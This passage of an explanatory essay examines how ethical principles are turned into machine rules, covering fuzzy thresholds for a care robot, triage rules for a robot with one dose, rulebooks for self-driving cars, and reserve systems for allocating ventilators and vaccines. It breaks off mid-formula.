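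Troquard and colleagues also apply the method to a queue, an allocation problem. A public office serves people by number, but someone further back goes first if they have a disability, they have asked for priority, and the person whose turn it is has agreed to give way to people with that disability. Ana has number 3, Bob has 4 and Luc, who is blind, has 5. At turn 3, the program calls Luc and thanks Ana. Bob loses nothing as long as Ana takes Luc's place at turn 5. But the rule doesn't give her his number. If the counter simply moves on, Ana is never called after giving way, a problem known as starvation.

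### How dressed is "dressed"?

Even with a formula that contains *d* and *h*, someone must still decide when a user counts as dressed or highly distressed. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) turn both into numbers using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

To define "dressed", the user gives each type of clothing a score. In the example, a dress scores 1, sleepwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a shirt 0.4, and socks or a hat 0.1. The robot counts only the best score of each type, so a second pair of socks adds nothing. It then adds these scores and compares the total with a threshold that the user also chooses, here 0.8. Someone wearing a shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, but someone wearing only a shirt does not.

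To judge whether someone is "highly distressed", the robot uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It sorts each into three overlapping bands, so a fast heart rate can be partly medium and partly high. Four inputs with three bands each make 81 combinations, and somebody has to label every one as low distress (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8). The robot averages the labels' values, giving more weight to the combinations that fit the readings better. If the result is above 0.6, it opens the curtains.

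Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold for overriding privacy at 0.6 because they find that the "high" distress curve outweighs the "medium" one above that point. Their worked example gives a result of 0.635. If only the medium and high labels contribute, their formula produces that number when medium has 55% of the weight and high has 45%. The robot would then expose an undressed person whose readings fit medium distress slightly better than high. The point where the curves cross also doesn't establish how much distress justifies overriding someone's privacy. The readings are indirect too, since a fever can raise temperature and pulse in someone who isn't distressed about the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the procedure but do not test it on people.

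### Rules for the robot with one dose

The same language can describe the robot with one dose and three casualties. The rules below give the dose to urgent cases first, unless it would hardly help them, and otherwise to the casualty whose survival it would improve most. They are an illustration, and real stakeholders might choose differently.

```
T1  when RankingReady then AssignGreatestGain within 5 seconds
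      unless urgentPresent then AssignMostUrgent within 5 seconds
      unless urgentGain < 0.10 then AssignGreatestGain within 5 seconds

T2  when TieFound then DrawLots within 1 second

T3  when DoseAssigned then not RankAgain within 20 seconds

T4  when ReachedCasualty then GiveDose within 10 seconds
      unless casualtyRefuses then RankAgain within 30 seconds
```

Here *urgentPresent* is true if anyone's estimated chance of surviving without the dose is below 0.20, and *urgentGain* is how much the dose would add to the most urgent casualty's chance. If nobody is urgent, *urgentGain* is zero, so T1 gives the same answer however one reads its chain of defeaters. The ranking program settles ties by lot before it issues *RankingReady*. It also leaves out anyone who has refused, because otherwise T4 could send the robot back to the same person forever.

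B's chance without the dose is 0.05, and the dose adds 0.40, so B gets it. If the dose added only 0.05, A would get it under the last clause of T1. That clause lets T1 avoid Persad and colleagues' objection that treating the sickest first ignores what treatment can achieve.

T3 prevents the dithering seen in Bristol by making the robot keep its choice for a while. If a casualty refused after ten seconds and T4 required a new ranking at once, T3 would forbid it. T4 therefore allows 30 seconds for the new ranking, so T3's ban ends before the deadline. Adding a defeater to T3, such as "unless the casualty has died", would not have solved every problem, because the language checks defeaters only when the trigger occurs. If the casualty died five seconds later, the ban would still last its full time.

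These are the places where an ethical idea became a measurement:

| Ethical idea | What the robot tests | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Estimated survival without the dose is below 0.20 | With a limit of 0.03, nobody is urgent and A gets the dose |
| Able to benefit | The dose adds at least 0.10 to the chance of survival | With a minimum of 0.45, B no longer qualifies and A gets the dose |
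| Greatest benefit | Largest gain in the chance of survival | Counting life-years would favour C over A when nobody is urgent |
| Equal claims | The two leading scores differ by less than 0.02 | With a margin of 0.15, A and B would draw lots when nobody is urgent |
| Commitment | No new ranking for 20 seconds | With half a second, the robot could start dithering again |
| Refusal | Speech software detects a "no" | Counting a shaken head would require software that recognises one |

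A threshold also creates a sharp boundary. Suppose the dose still adds 0.40 to B's chance of survival. B gets the dose if B's chance without it is 0.19, but A gets it if B's chance is 0.21. Given how many signs the robots in the DARPA trial missed or got wrong, a difference of 0.02 between two estimates would probably mean very little.

### What the method leaves to judgement

Townsend's team claims that the method connects abstract principles to working rules, and that the finished rules can serve as evidence that people can trust a robot. Calinescu and colleagues go further, calling this approach "the only way" to ensure that an agent responds as a person following the same norms would. They argue that traditional requirements engineering lacks the tools for the task, but they do not test their approach against an alternative, so their evidence does not establish that it is the only way.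 The curtain example shows that the method can expose a hidden conflict and record how a group resolved it, but not that another group would reach the same rule or that users would be better off with it.

The team is more cautious about feasibility, calling the work a proof of concept that sets aside many practical difficulties, including technical limits and the way real organisations work. It also assumes for simplicity that the initial list of principles is complete. Feng and colleagues later applied the language more widely, analysing 233 rules across nine case studies. Writing consistent rules is still hard. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) reports a small study in which experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair faulty rule sets. Without help from a language model,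 they fixed only half the faults.

Software can do some of the writing. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes templates that automatically turn a model of stakeholders' goals into SLEEC rules, but people still have to supply the goals. Townsend's team insists that applying a principle always takes judgement. The team accepts that a rule about privacy captures only some of what privacy means, that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater, and that some moral conflicts may have no resolution. Deciding when to stop refining a rule also takes judgement, and the team suggests stopping when further refinement no longer adds confidence.

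Calinescu and colleagues still list how to tell when a set of rules is sufficient as an open problem. They would cancel a project whose stakeholders could not agree on the requirements, and they regard this as a good outcome because it keeps a robot that might violate people's norms out of use. For the robot with one dose, unresolved disagreement about what "urgent" means would leave a human medic to choose among A, B and C, if one could reach them in time.

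## How are rules ranked when they conflict?

An "unless" clause settles only a conflict that someone foresaw. For other conflicts, the robot needs a general method for combining its rules, usually a lexical order, a weighted sum or a partial order. These methods can give different answers even when everyone accepts the same facts and criteria. Suppose the people writing the rules for the robot with one dose agree to consider only two criteria, the gain in the chance of survival and the years a survivor would have left. Patient A has a gain of 0.50 and 10 years, B has 0.40 and 30, and C has 0.30 and 50.

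### Gain first, years second

A lexical order ranks casualties the way a dictionary orders words, using each criterion only to break ties on the ones before it. Each casualty's scores form a list, *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, with the most important criterion first. Casualty *x* ranks above *y* if *x* has the higher score at the first place where their lists differ. The robot ranks the casualties A, B, C if gain comes first and C, B, A if years come first.

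Under a strict ranking, nobody has to decide how many years of life are worth a given chance of survival. The top criterion also always takes precedence, which suits safety rules because no amount of passenger comfort can then justify a collision. But even a trivial difference on the top criterion decides the outcome. A casualty with a gain in survival chance of 0.501 and one year to live would take priority over a casualty with a gain of 0.500 and fifty years. Because two estimates are rarely exactly equal, the robot would rarely consider years at all.

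### Near-ties that form a cycle

The obvious fix is to treat small differences as ties. For example, gains within 0.15 of each other could count as tied, with priority going to the casualty who has more years left to live.

| Pair | Difference in gain | Tied? | Years left | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 | Yes | 10 and 30 | B |
| B and C | 0.10 | Yes | 30 and 50 | C |
| A and C | 0.20 | No | Not considered | A |

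Each comparison looks sensible by itself, but B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so there is no best casualty. The cycle arises because A and B are within 0.15 of each other, and so are B and C, but A and C are not. Any tolerance from 0.10 up to just under 0.20 produces the same cycle here. The psychologist Amos Tversky described this pattern in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), and found that some people's choices between gambles formed the same kind of cycle when neighbouring gambles differed only slightly in the odds.

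Suppose the rules rank casualty B over A, C over B, and A over C. A robot that compared two casualties, then compared the winner with the third, would give the dose to whichever casualty it considered last. If it kept rechecking on the way, it would turn from A to B to C and back to A, even with perfect estimates. A commitment rule would stop this, but the dose would then go to whichever casualty the robot happened to favor when it committed.

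Comparing everyone with the leader removes the cycle. A leads with 0.50, only B is within 0.15 of that, and B wins on years. If A refuses the drug, B becomes the leader, C is within 0.15 of B, and C wins on years. A's refusal has moved the dose from B to C, although nothing about B or C has changed.

A fixed target avoids this problem too. If a gain of 0.35 is enough, A and B both qualify and B wins on years, whether or not A refuses. The dose goes to A if the target is 0.45 and to C if it is 0.30. The two criteria don't determine the target, so whoever sets it also affects which casualty gets the dose.

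### How much survival is a year worth?

A weighted sum turns all the criteria into one score. Each criterion gets a positive weight, and *x* beats *y* if *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ is larger than the same sum for *y*. The ranking cannot form a cycle, because it only compares numbers. For the dose, let *w* be the weight on gain, and divide years by 50 so that neither criterion exceeds 1:

score = *w* × gain + (1 − *w*) × years ÷ 50

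| Casualty | Score | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.8 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 + 0.3*w* | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.6 − 0.2*w* | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| C | 1 − 0.7*w* | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

A wins when *w* is above 0.8, C wins when it is below, and all three tie at exactly 0.8. B never wins alone because its gain and years are each the average of A's and C's, so its score is halfway between theirs at every weight. B would win for weights between about 0.78 and 0.82 if its gain were 0.41, but would never tie for first if its gain were 0.39. Under a weighted sum, a compromise candidate like B may never win outright, whatever the weights are. Such candidates can do better under other formulas. For example, taking the square root of both terms before weighting them would give B the dose at *w* = 0.8, with a score of 0.661 to A's 0.655 and C's 0.638.

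Weighted sums handle trivial differences well. The casualty with fifty years would be chosen over the one with a gain of 0.501 and a single year unless *w* were above about 0.999. However, a weighted sum requires accepting a conversion rate between the criteria. At *w* = 0.8, one percentage point of survival is worth two years of life, so the choice between A and C depends on whether a point is worth more or less than two years.

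This rate depends on the scale as well as the weight. If an engineer divides years by 100 instead of 50, the switch from C to A comes at *w* = 0.67. If a committee had agreed to give survival 70% of the weight, the dose would now go to A instead of C. A weighted sum also lets enough of a minor good outweigh a major one, so a car that adds up comfort, speed and safety might accept a slightly higher risk of a crash for a smoother ride.

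### Leaving some pairs unranked

A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. It is a relation, "at least as good as", with three properties. Everything is at least as good as itself. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. Two different things are never each at least as good as the other. In the simplest version, *x* beats *y* if *x* is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

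If we add a casualty D with a gain of 0.35 and 20 years left, B beats D on both criteria, so the robot can rule D out without weights or priorities. But in any pair from A, B and C, each casualty beats the other on one criterion, so the order ranks neither above the other. The order relies only on judgements that few people would dispute, and these aren't enough for the robot to choose among A, B and C.

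### Rulebooks

Designers of self-driving cars need to fix some priorities strictly and leave others to be decided later. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a format that allows both, which the company nuTonomy used for its cars. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a possible outcome, such as the paths of all the vehicles in a scene, violates the rule, with zero meaning full compliance.

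A speed-limit rule could return the number of seconds the car spent above 45 km/h. A yes-or-no rule would be less useful, because once a car had to break the limit briefly, slowing down again would not reduce the violation. A collision rule could return the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a crash still brakes. The format rules out no outcome, because sometimes every available outcome is terrible and the car still has to take the least bad one.

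A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a pre-order, which is like a partial order except that different rules can share a rank. This order is used to rank outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-priority rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*). In other words, *x* may violate a rule more than *y* does only if it violates a higher-priority rule less. For example, if the collision rule ranks above the line rule, swerving across a double line to avoid a crash is better than crashing to avoid crossing the line. If every rule ranks strictly above or below every other, the definition gives the lexical order.

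Two rules in a rulebook can be related in three ways. The driving examples below come from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026).

| Relation | Driving example | If the two rules are gain and years |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable: one ranks higher | Avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly | A gets the dose if gain is higher, C if years is higher |
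| Equivalent: equal rank | Staying in the drivable area and respecting lane direction | No answer until someone combines them into one score |
| Incomparable: no ranking | Safety of property and safety of animals | No answer until someone ranks them, or makes them equal and combines them |

Wongpiromsarn treats weighted sums as the case in which all the rules have equal rank. But equal rank does not supply the weights, and until someone chooses them, equivalent rules leave A, B and C as unranked as incomparable ones do. Under the definitions of Censi and colleagues, later changes must keep equivalent rules equivalent, so a group that declares gain and years equal can no longer put either one first. A group that calls them incomparable can still put either one first or declare them equal later.

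Designers can extend a rulebook by ranking two incomparable rules, merging equivalent rules into one (for example, as a sum with positive weights), or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference between outcomes in the original rulebook, although adding a rule higher up could. An international body could therefore publish a short rulebook, a country could add its own traffic laws, and a manufacturer could fill in the rest, without overturning the original preferences.

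### Two paths round an obstacle

A car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths. Path *a* stops behind the obstacle. Path *b* stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle. Paths *c* and *d* leave enough clearance but cross the lane boundary, and *d* is the longer of the two. The rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and keeping the path short lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, with neither above the other.

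This is enough to rank *b* above *a*, and *c* above *d* above *a*. It does not rank *b* against *c*, because *b* violates clearance, *c* violates lane keeping, and no higher rule separates them. *b* ranks higher if the designers put lane keeping above clearance, and *c* ranks higher if they do the reverse. When Censi and colleagues gave the planner of a Renault Zoe research car each ranking in turn, it stayed in the lane under one and crossed the boundary under the other.

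They regard such gaps as a strength, because a specification should leave details that nobody cares about to the implementer. That makes sense for many details of driving, but a rulebook doesn't show whether people left a gap because they were indifferent or because they disagreed.

In another of their experiments, the planner's input showed two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. At 9.5 metres per second and with limited braking, the car could not avoid hitting one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner steered into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would crash at a lower speed. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault over those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way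 vehicle at a higher speed, because that collision would not be its fault.

Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in production. They estimated that fully covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", sorted into about a dozen ranked groups. They thought human safety should rank first and every other priority was open to debate. They wanted public discussion and regulation, not engineers, to settle the priorities that involve safety or liability.

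### Someone has to complete the order

In practice, engineers complete the order because a car can follow only one path. Developers at nuTonomy resolved the remaining ambiguities until the rules formed a total order, in which every rule ranks above or below every other. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) requires any two rules to be either ranked or equivalent, so no two rules are incomparable.

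Xiao and colleagues' controller first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If none exists, it relaxes the lowest-priority group of rules, then the next group, then both together, and continues upwards until it finds a path. They tested it with eight rules in three simulated scenes. They also used the ranking to judge hand-drawn paths, failing any path for which the controller could find a better one. In one scene, the hand-drawn path broke only the minimum speed limit, with a violation score of 0.682. It failed because the controller's path broke the same rule with a score of 0.539. Xiao and colleagues note that a test this strict could fail too many acceptable paths.

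The controller also showed how a lexical order can go wrong. In one scene, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked car, and the controller stopped behind the car. This broke only the lowest-ranked rule, minimum speed, so no path could rank higher unless the car moved faster. Xiao and colleagues thought this behaviour might not be desirable, so they relaxed the lane-keeping rule as well, and the controller drove round the parked car. They preferred this path, although it ranked lower by their own definition because it broke a more important rule.

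Completing the order appears mathematically harmless. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on an earlier proof that designers can refine any rulebook into a total order, and that whatever is optimal under the total order is also optimal under the original. Its algorithm therefore starts from a total order, "without loss of generality".

That is correct, but "optimal" in an incomplete order means only that no option ranks strictly higher. If gain and years are incomparable, A, B and C are all optimal. Putting gain first selects A, putting years first selects C, and the result allows either choice. The result guarantees that completing the order will not contradict anything the group has agreed on, but it does not help them decide where they have no agreement.

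People's judgements can also guide the completion. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, starts with a default ranking of rule groups and people's comparisons of driving paths. An algorithm then swaps the priorities of groups and keeps the swaps that make the ranking agree more closely with those comparisons. For the robot with one dose, the designers would ask people to choose between options such as A and C, and the resulting ranking would depend on whom they asked.

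A system can follow a total order without checking one rule at a time. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) optimises a ranked list of five driving rules, from avoiding collisions down to keeping in lane, using a single adjustable score. The dose example shows why the adjustment matters. A weight on gain close to 1 nearly reproduces the lexical order, but at any fixed weight below 1, years can still outweigh a small enough difference in gain.

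### One ranking, four winners

Even a settled ranking leaves room for choice when outcomes are uncertain. Wongpiromsarn gives every rule a measure of risk and a fixed threshold, which works like the target gain of 0.35 in the dose example. Risks at or below the threshold count as zero, and above it only the excess counts. This keeps the top rule from deciding every comparison. Because the threshold doesn't depend on which pair of options the car is comparing, it can't create a cycle.

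In the paper's example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. Slowing down makes a pedestrian more likely to step out, because the car appears to be giving way. The collision rule measures harm by the square of the speed at impact.

| Option | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Harm if one does | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at 15 m/s | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
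| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard and stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Move 1 metre out of the lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions ranks highest, followed by keeping in lane, and then traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are not ranked against each other. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going, since that breaks no other rule. If the designer accepts only a smaller chance, the choice is between stopping and moving over, and depends on whether the designer tolerates the car being a metre outside its lane. Slowing down gently has the highest expected harm of the four options, but it is chosen if the designer considers only the worst case, tolerates a harm of 175 but not 225, and does not tolerate leaving the lane.

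Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every measure and threshold. The formalism still lets an investigator see which threshold made the car keep going. But a regulator who fixed only the ranking of the rules would have left all four options open.

### Weighing facts instead of principles

Weighted argumentation starts from the conflict instead of a ranking. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, represent each ethical principle as an assumption that arguments can defeat. An argument combines principles with facts to derive a conclusion, such as an action. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of a principle the other depends on.

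In one example, a care robot's patient refuses medication. The principle "act beneficently" and the risk to the patient's health support giving the drug, while "respect autonomy" and the refusal support withholding it. Giving the drug despite the refusal contradicts autonomy, and withholding it despite the risk contradicts beneficence. The program therefore returns two consistent positions, each keeping one principle and rejecting the other. If the patient does not refuse, it returns a single position that satisfies both.

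Baldi and colleagues assign weights to the facts but deliberately not to the principles. On a scale of 0 to 10, they give the risk a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9. An argument is as strong as its weakest fact, so the argument for giving the drug scores 7 and the argument for withholding it scores 9. They read this as a slight recommendation to withhold, which a human can override. A user can also set an "inconsistency budget", the weight of attacks that the program may ignore. With a budget of 7 or more, the program also returns a position that keeps both principles and supports both actions, which shows the user how much contradiction accepting both would involve.

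Comparing 9 with 7 still assumes that a point of refusal counts for as much as a point of risk. That is a rate of conversion between autonomy and beneficence, like the one between survival and years, even though neither principle has an explicit weight. The recommendation also depends on the risk score of 7, which Baldi and colleagues assume for a patient whose condition is 90% severe and whose mental capacity is reduced by 80%. Elsewhere in the paper, a patient with the same two figures has a risk of 95%. With a score of 9.5, the recommendation would be to give the drug.

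They say their method "disentangles, rather than solve" ethical conflicts, and they name medical triage as a promising application. A medic could use it to see which principles favour A and which favour C. A robot out of radio contact would need a further rule to choose between the positions the program returned.

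## How can several principles share one supply?

Unlike a robot with one dose, which has to follow a single ranking, a hospital with forty ventilators can allocate some of them by one principle and the rest by another. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, however, medical planners usually put every patient on one list, and some planners gave up a principle they cared about because they couldn't incorporate it into the ranking.

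### One score for everyone

*Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) reports that nearly all US state guidelines for a ventilator shortage recommend a points system. The points usually come from the SOFA score, which assigns up to 4 points for failure in each of six organ systems, including the lungs, liver and kidneys. A high total means a high risk of death, so patients with low totals get ventilators first in order to save the most lives.

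Task forces in New York and Minnesota also wanted to include instrumental value, so they considered giving extra points to essential staff, who could go on to save others. To see the difficulty, suppose there are six patients, three of them hospital staff (S1 to S3) and three not (N1 to N3). Their priority scores, where higher means a stronger claim, are: S1 90, N1 80, S2 70, N2 60, S3 50 and N3 40.

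| Bonus for staff | Who gets four ventilators | Who gets three ventilators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S1, N1, S2, N2 | S1, N1, S2 |
| 5 | S1, N1, S2, N2 | S1, N1, S2 |
| 15 | S1, S2, N1, S3 | S1, S2, N1 |
| 35 | S1, S2, S3, N1 | S1, S2, S3 |

A bonus of 5 points is too small for the principle to have any effect. A bonus of 35 puts all the staff first, and if there are only three ventilators, nobody else gets one. A bonus of 15 looks like a reasonable compromise, but only for these scores. If each staff member had scored 20 points higher, a bonus of 15 would also have put all the staff first. A committee has to fix the bonus before it knows who will fall ill.

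The Minnesota task force feared that essential staff would take most or all of the ventilators. New York's task force wrote that giving staff priority "may leave no ventilators for community members, including children". Both dropped the extra points for staff, and so abandoned the principle of giving them priority. A lexical order, with scores first and staff status second, would have kept that principle, but only to break ties.

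A single score can also disadvantage a group even when group membership is not part of the score. In *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, a study of 498 intensive-care patients, Black patients were nearly twice as likely as all other patients to fall into the lowest priority group. *COVID-19 double jeopardy* argues that prioritizing those most likely to benefit perpetuates existing disadvantage in this way.

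### Splitting the supply

In April 2020, the economists Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues circulated an alternative, later published as *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2024). They attribute the ethical limits of priority systems largely to the use of the same ranking for every unit. Their reserve system divides the supply into categories. Each category has its own priority order and a quota, the number of units it contains. A category can also be limited to certain people, such as hospital staff.

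Each reserved share can have its own priority order. When the health districts of Richmond and Henrico in Virginia distributed vaccines in March 2021, they reserved 50% for people aged 65 and over, 23% for frontline essential workers, 23% for younger adults with other illnesses, and 4% for people in shared care settings and those remaining from the previous phase. Among people aged 65 and over, priority depended on age, race and ethnicity, and how badly the disease and poverty had affected the area where a person lived. Among the younger adults with other illnesses, lack of health insurance counted instead of where they lived.

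A committee can still argue about the quotas, but it no longer has to decide how many survival points a nurse's future patients are worth. According to a summary by Indiana CTSI, a medical research institute, the proposal's designers expect this to reduce the risk that one principle dominates the others. The quota has to be a share of the supply rather than a fixed number. If a hospital reserves two ventilators for staff and has only two left, staff get both, which the task forces wanted to avoid.

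A category may also have more units than eligible claimants. A hard reserve leaves the spare units unused, while a soft reserve gives them to people outside the category, usually in order of a general ranking. Leaving a ventilator idle while someone dies for lack of it would be hard to defend, so a soft reserve seems the obvious choice when all the patients need help at once. If patients arrive over several days, a spare ventilator given away today may not be available for a nurse who needs it tomorrow, so the rule needs a limit on how long to hold it.

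A lottery can apply several principles to a single dose, which can't be divided into categories, by weighting each candidate's chance of getting it. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* describes a US health system whose lottery gave people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods a higher chance of receiving the drug. The robot with one dose could likewise give B a 60% chance and A a 40% chance, if its designers could agree on those numbers.

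### Which units go first?

The six patients are again in the order S1, N1, S2, N2, S3, N3, without any bonus. The hospital has four ventilators, two reserved for staff and two open to everyone, and it uses the same scores in both categories.

| Units filled first | Reserved units | Open units | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | S1, S2 | N1, N2 | S3, N3 |
| Open | S2, S3 | S1, N1 | N2, N3 |

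With the same quotas and scores, the processing order decides whether N2 or S3 gets the last ventilator, because S1 qualifies for both categories. If S1 takes a reserved unit, only one is left for the lower-scoring staff, S2 and S3. If S1 takes an open unit, both reserved units are left for them.

Filling the reserved units first is called a minimum guarantee, because it ensures that staff get at least two ventilators. Here it has no effect, since S1, N1, S2 and N2 would get the four ventilators on score alone. Filling the open units first is called over-and-above, because staff get two ventilators on top of any they win in open competition. The two methods give the same result if staff have the lowest scores. For example, with the order N1, N2, N3, S1, S2, S3, both give the ventilators to N1, N2, S1 and S2.

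The hospital could also alternate between categories. There are six ways to order two reserved and two open units, and four of them give the last ventilator to S3. N2 gets it only if both reserved units come first or if the hospital alternates starting with a reserved unit. Sönmez reports a general theorem that, with a single protected group and a shared ranking, moving a reserved unit later never reduces the number of units the protected group gets and may increase it.

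Boston's school system filled reserved and open seats in the wrong order for at least eight years. From 1999 its policy was to reserve half the seats at each school for children who lived within walking distance, as a compromise between supporters of neighbourhood schools and supporters of wider choice. The software adopted in 2005 considered nearby children for the reserved seats first. The nearby children with the best lottery numbers took those seats, so those with worse numbers had to compete for the open ones. Sönmez and his colleagues found that the results were almost the same as if there had been no neighbourhood priority. After they explained this to the school committee in 2013, the city abolished the priority.

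If a policy does not specify the order, the programmer's choice becomes the policy, as it did in Boston.

### People who fit several categories

The choice of category also matters when people qualify for more than one reserve. Suppose a clinic reserves one dose for staff and one for people over 65. A 67-year-old nurse qualifies for both, and a 30-year-old porter qualifies only for the staff dose. If the nurse takes the staff dose, the other dose goes unused and the porter gets nothing. If she takes the over-65 dose, both people get one.

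Aziz and Brandl (2021), in *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing*, look for a method that avoids such losses even when each category ranks people differently. They require these properties:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Nobody gets a unit from a category they do not qualify for |
| Respect for priorities | Nobody goes without while someone ranked lower in a category gets one of its units |
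| Non-wastefulness | No unit stays unused while someone eligible for it goes without |
| Maximum size | Eligible people receive as many units as possible |
| Strategyproofness | Nobody who would miss out can get a unit by hiding their eligibility or lowering their own rank |

Maximum size is stricter than non-wastefulness. When the nurse takes the staff dose, the allocation is non-wasteful because the porter isn't eligible for the remaining dose. But only one person gets a dose, when two could have.

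The Reverse Rejecting rule starts with a baseline order of all the claimants, such as a general ranking by medical need. It works up from the bottom, rejecting each person it can without reducing the number of units used. After rejecting someone, it cannot give a category's units to anybody who ranks below that person in that category.

Suppose four people want the clinic's two doses. The staff category ranks Pia first, then Tom, then Quinn. The over-65s' category ranks Pia ahead of Rosa. The baseline order is Pia, Quinn, Rosa, Tom, so the program considers Tom first.

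1. Without Tom, the staff dose can't go to Quinn, who ranks below him. But Pia can take it and Rosa can take the other, so the program rejects Tom.
2. Without Rosa as well, only Pia could take a dose and the other would go unused. The program keeps Rosa.
3. Without Quinn, Pia and Rosa can still use both doses, so the program rejects Quinn.
4. Without Pia, nobody could take either dose, because she ranks first for both. The program keeps her and gives her the staff dose, and Rosa gets the other.

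Aziz and Brandl prove that the rule has all five properties and that a computer can run it quickly, with at most one matching calculation per claimant. They also prove that every allocation with the eligibility, priority and maximum-size properties is a possible result of the rule under some baseline order. The example has two such allocations, since Pia could instead take the over-65s' dose and leave the staff dose to Tom. Rosa gets a dose instead of Tom only because she is higher in the baseline order, so whoever sets that order decides between them.

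The guarantee against manipulation covers only people who hide a qualification. Preventing someone from falsely claiming to work at the hospital takes an identity check.

A second version of the rule, Smart Reverse Rejecting, handles open units. The designers choose how many of them to fill before the reserved units and how many to fill afterwards, so the method can produce either result in the ventilator example. It also avoids leaving a reserved unit unused when someone eligible could have taken it, which can happen if the open units are simply filled first. Without S3, for example, S1 and N1 would take the open ventilators, S2 would take a reserved one, and the other reserved one would have no eligible claimant. The smart version gives someone an early open unit only if the people left can still fill as many reserved units as possible, so S1 and S2 get the reserved ventilators and N1 and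 N2 get the open ones.

### How Massachusetts came to consider reserves

Two days after the economists circulated their paper in April 2020, the *Boston Globe* reported that new Massachusetts ventilator guidelines gave preference to medical personnel. Sönmez and his colleagues read the guidelines and found that the recommended points system gave them no preference, although some ambiguous wording suggested that it did. They guessed that the working group had run into the same problem as the task forces in New York and Minnesota.

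They emailed Robert Truog, who belonged to the group and directed Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics. He replied the next day and suggested including Govind Persad, lead author of the 2009 paper on allocation principles, and Douglas White, who had designed a leading points system for ventilators. All three came to support reserves. Together with the economists, they recommended the idea to other doctors under the name "categorized priority system".

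Massachusetts did not adopt it for ventilators. But in November 2020, when the first antibody treatments for COVID-19 were scarce, another member of the working group asked the economists for help. The state then recommended making 80% of the treatments open to all eligible patients and reserving 20% for people from socially vulnerable or hard-hit areas. In both categories, patients who were at least 65 or had a body mass index of at least 35 came first, and a lottery set the order within each tier. Under the guidance, hospitals were to fill the open category first. In December the state reserved 20% of its vaccines for hard-hit and vulnerable communities in the same over-and-above form.

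Sönmez helped to lead the campaign he describes, so his account may overstate how much the economists' arguments mattered. It does show that the format was flexible, because the economists started with the problem of giving priority to medical staff and Massachusetts used their solution to help disadvantaged areas instead.

### Should the rule change as supply shrinks?

A reserve of 20% stays at 20% no matter how scarce the drug becomes. Emergency medicine often switches principles in a crisis, from treating the sickest first to treating those most likely to survive first. When Hurricane Katrina cut off a New Orleans hospital in 2005, staff began the evacuation with patients who could walk and ended it with the critically ill.

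In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) describe this change mathematically. A utilitarian rule maximises the average chance of survival. A Rawlsian rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, maximises the worst-off person's chance. They want a rule closer to the utilitarian one when society's overall welfare is low and closer to the Rawlsian one when it is high.

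A simple switch between the utilitarian and Rawlsian rules can contradict itself. Suppose there is one ventilator, which doubles a patient's chance of survival, and two patients whose chances without it are 0.1 and 0.5. The planner uses the utilitarian rule in a crisis and the Rawlsian rule otherwise, and declares a crisis whenever welfare is below 0.4. In a crisis, the planner gives the ventilator to the stronger patient, which raises average survival to 0.55, so there is no crisis. The Rawlsian rule then applies, and the planner gives the ventilator to the weaker patient. Welfare is now the worst-off patient's chance, which is 0.2, so there is a crisis after all. A program that rechecked its own conclusion would go back and forth like the Bristol robot.

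Echenique and colleagues avoid this by mixing the two rules gradually and requiring the mixture to match the welfare it produces. Let *m* be the average chance of survival, *w* the lowest chance, and *v* overall welfare. Then

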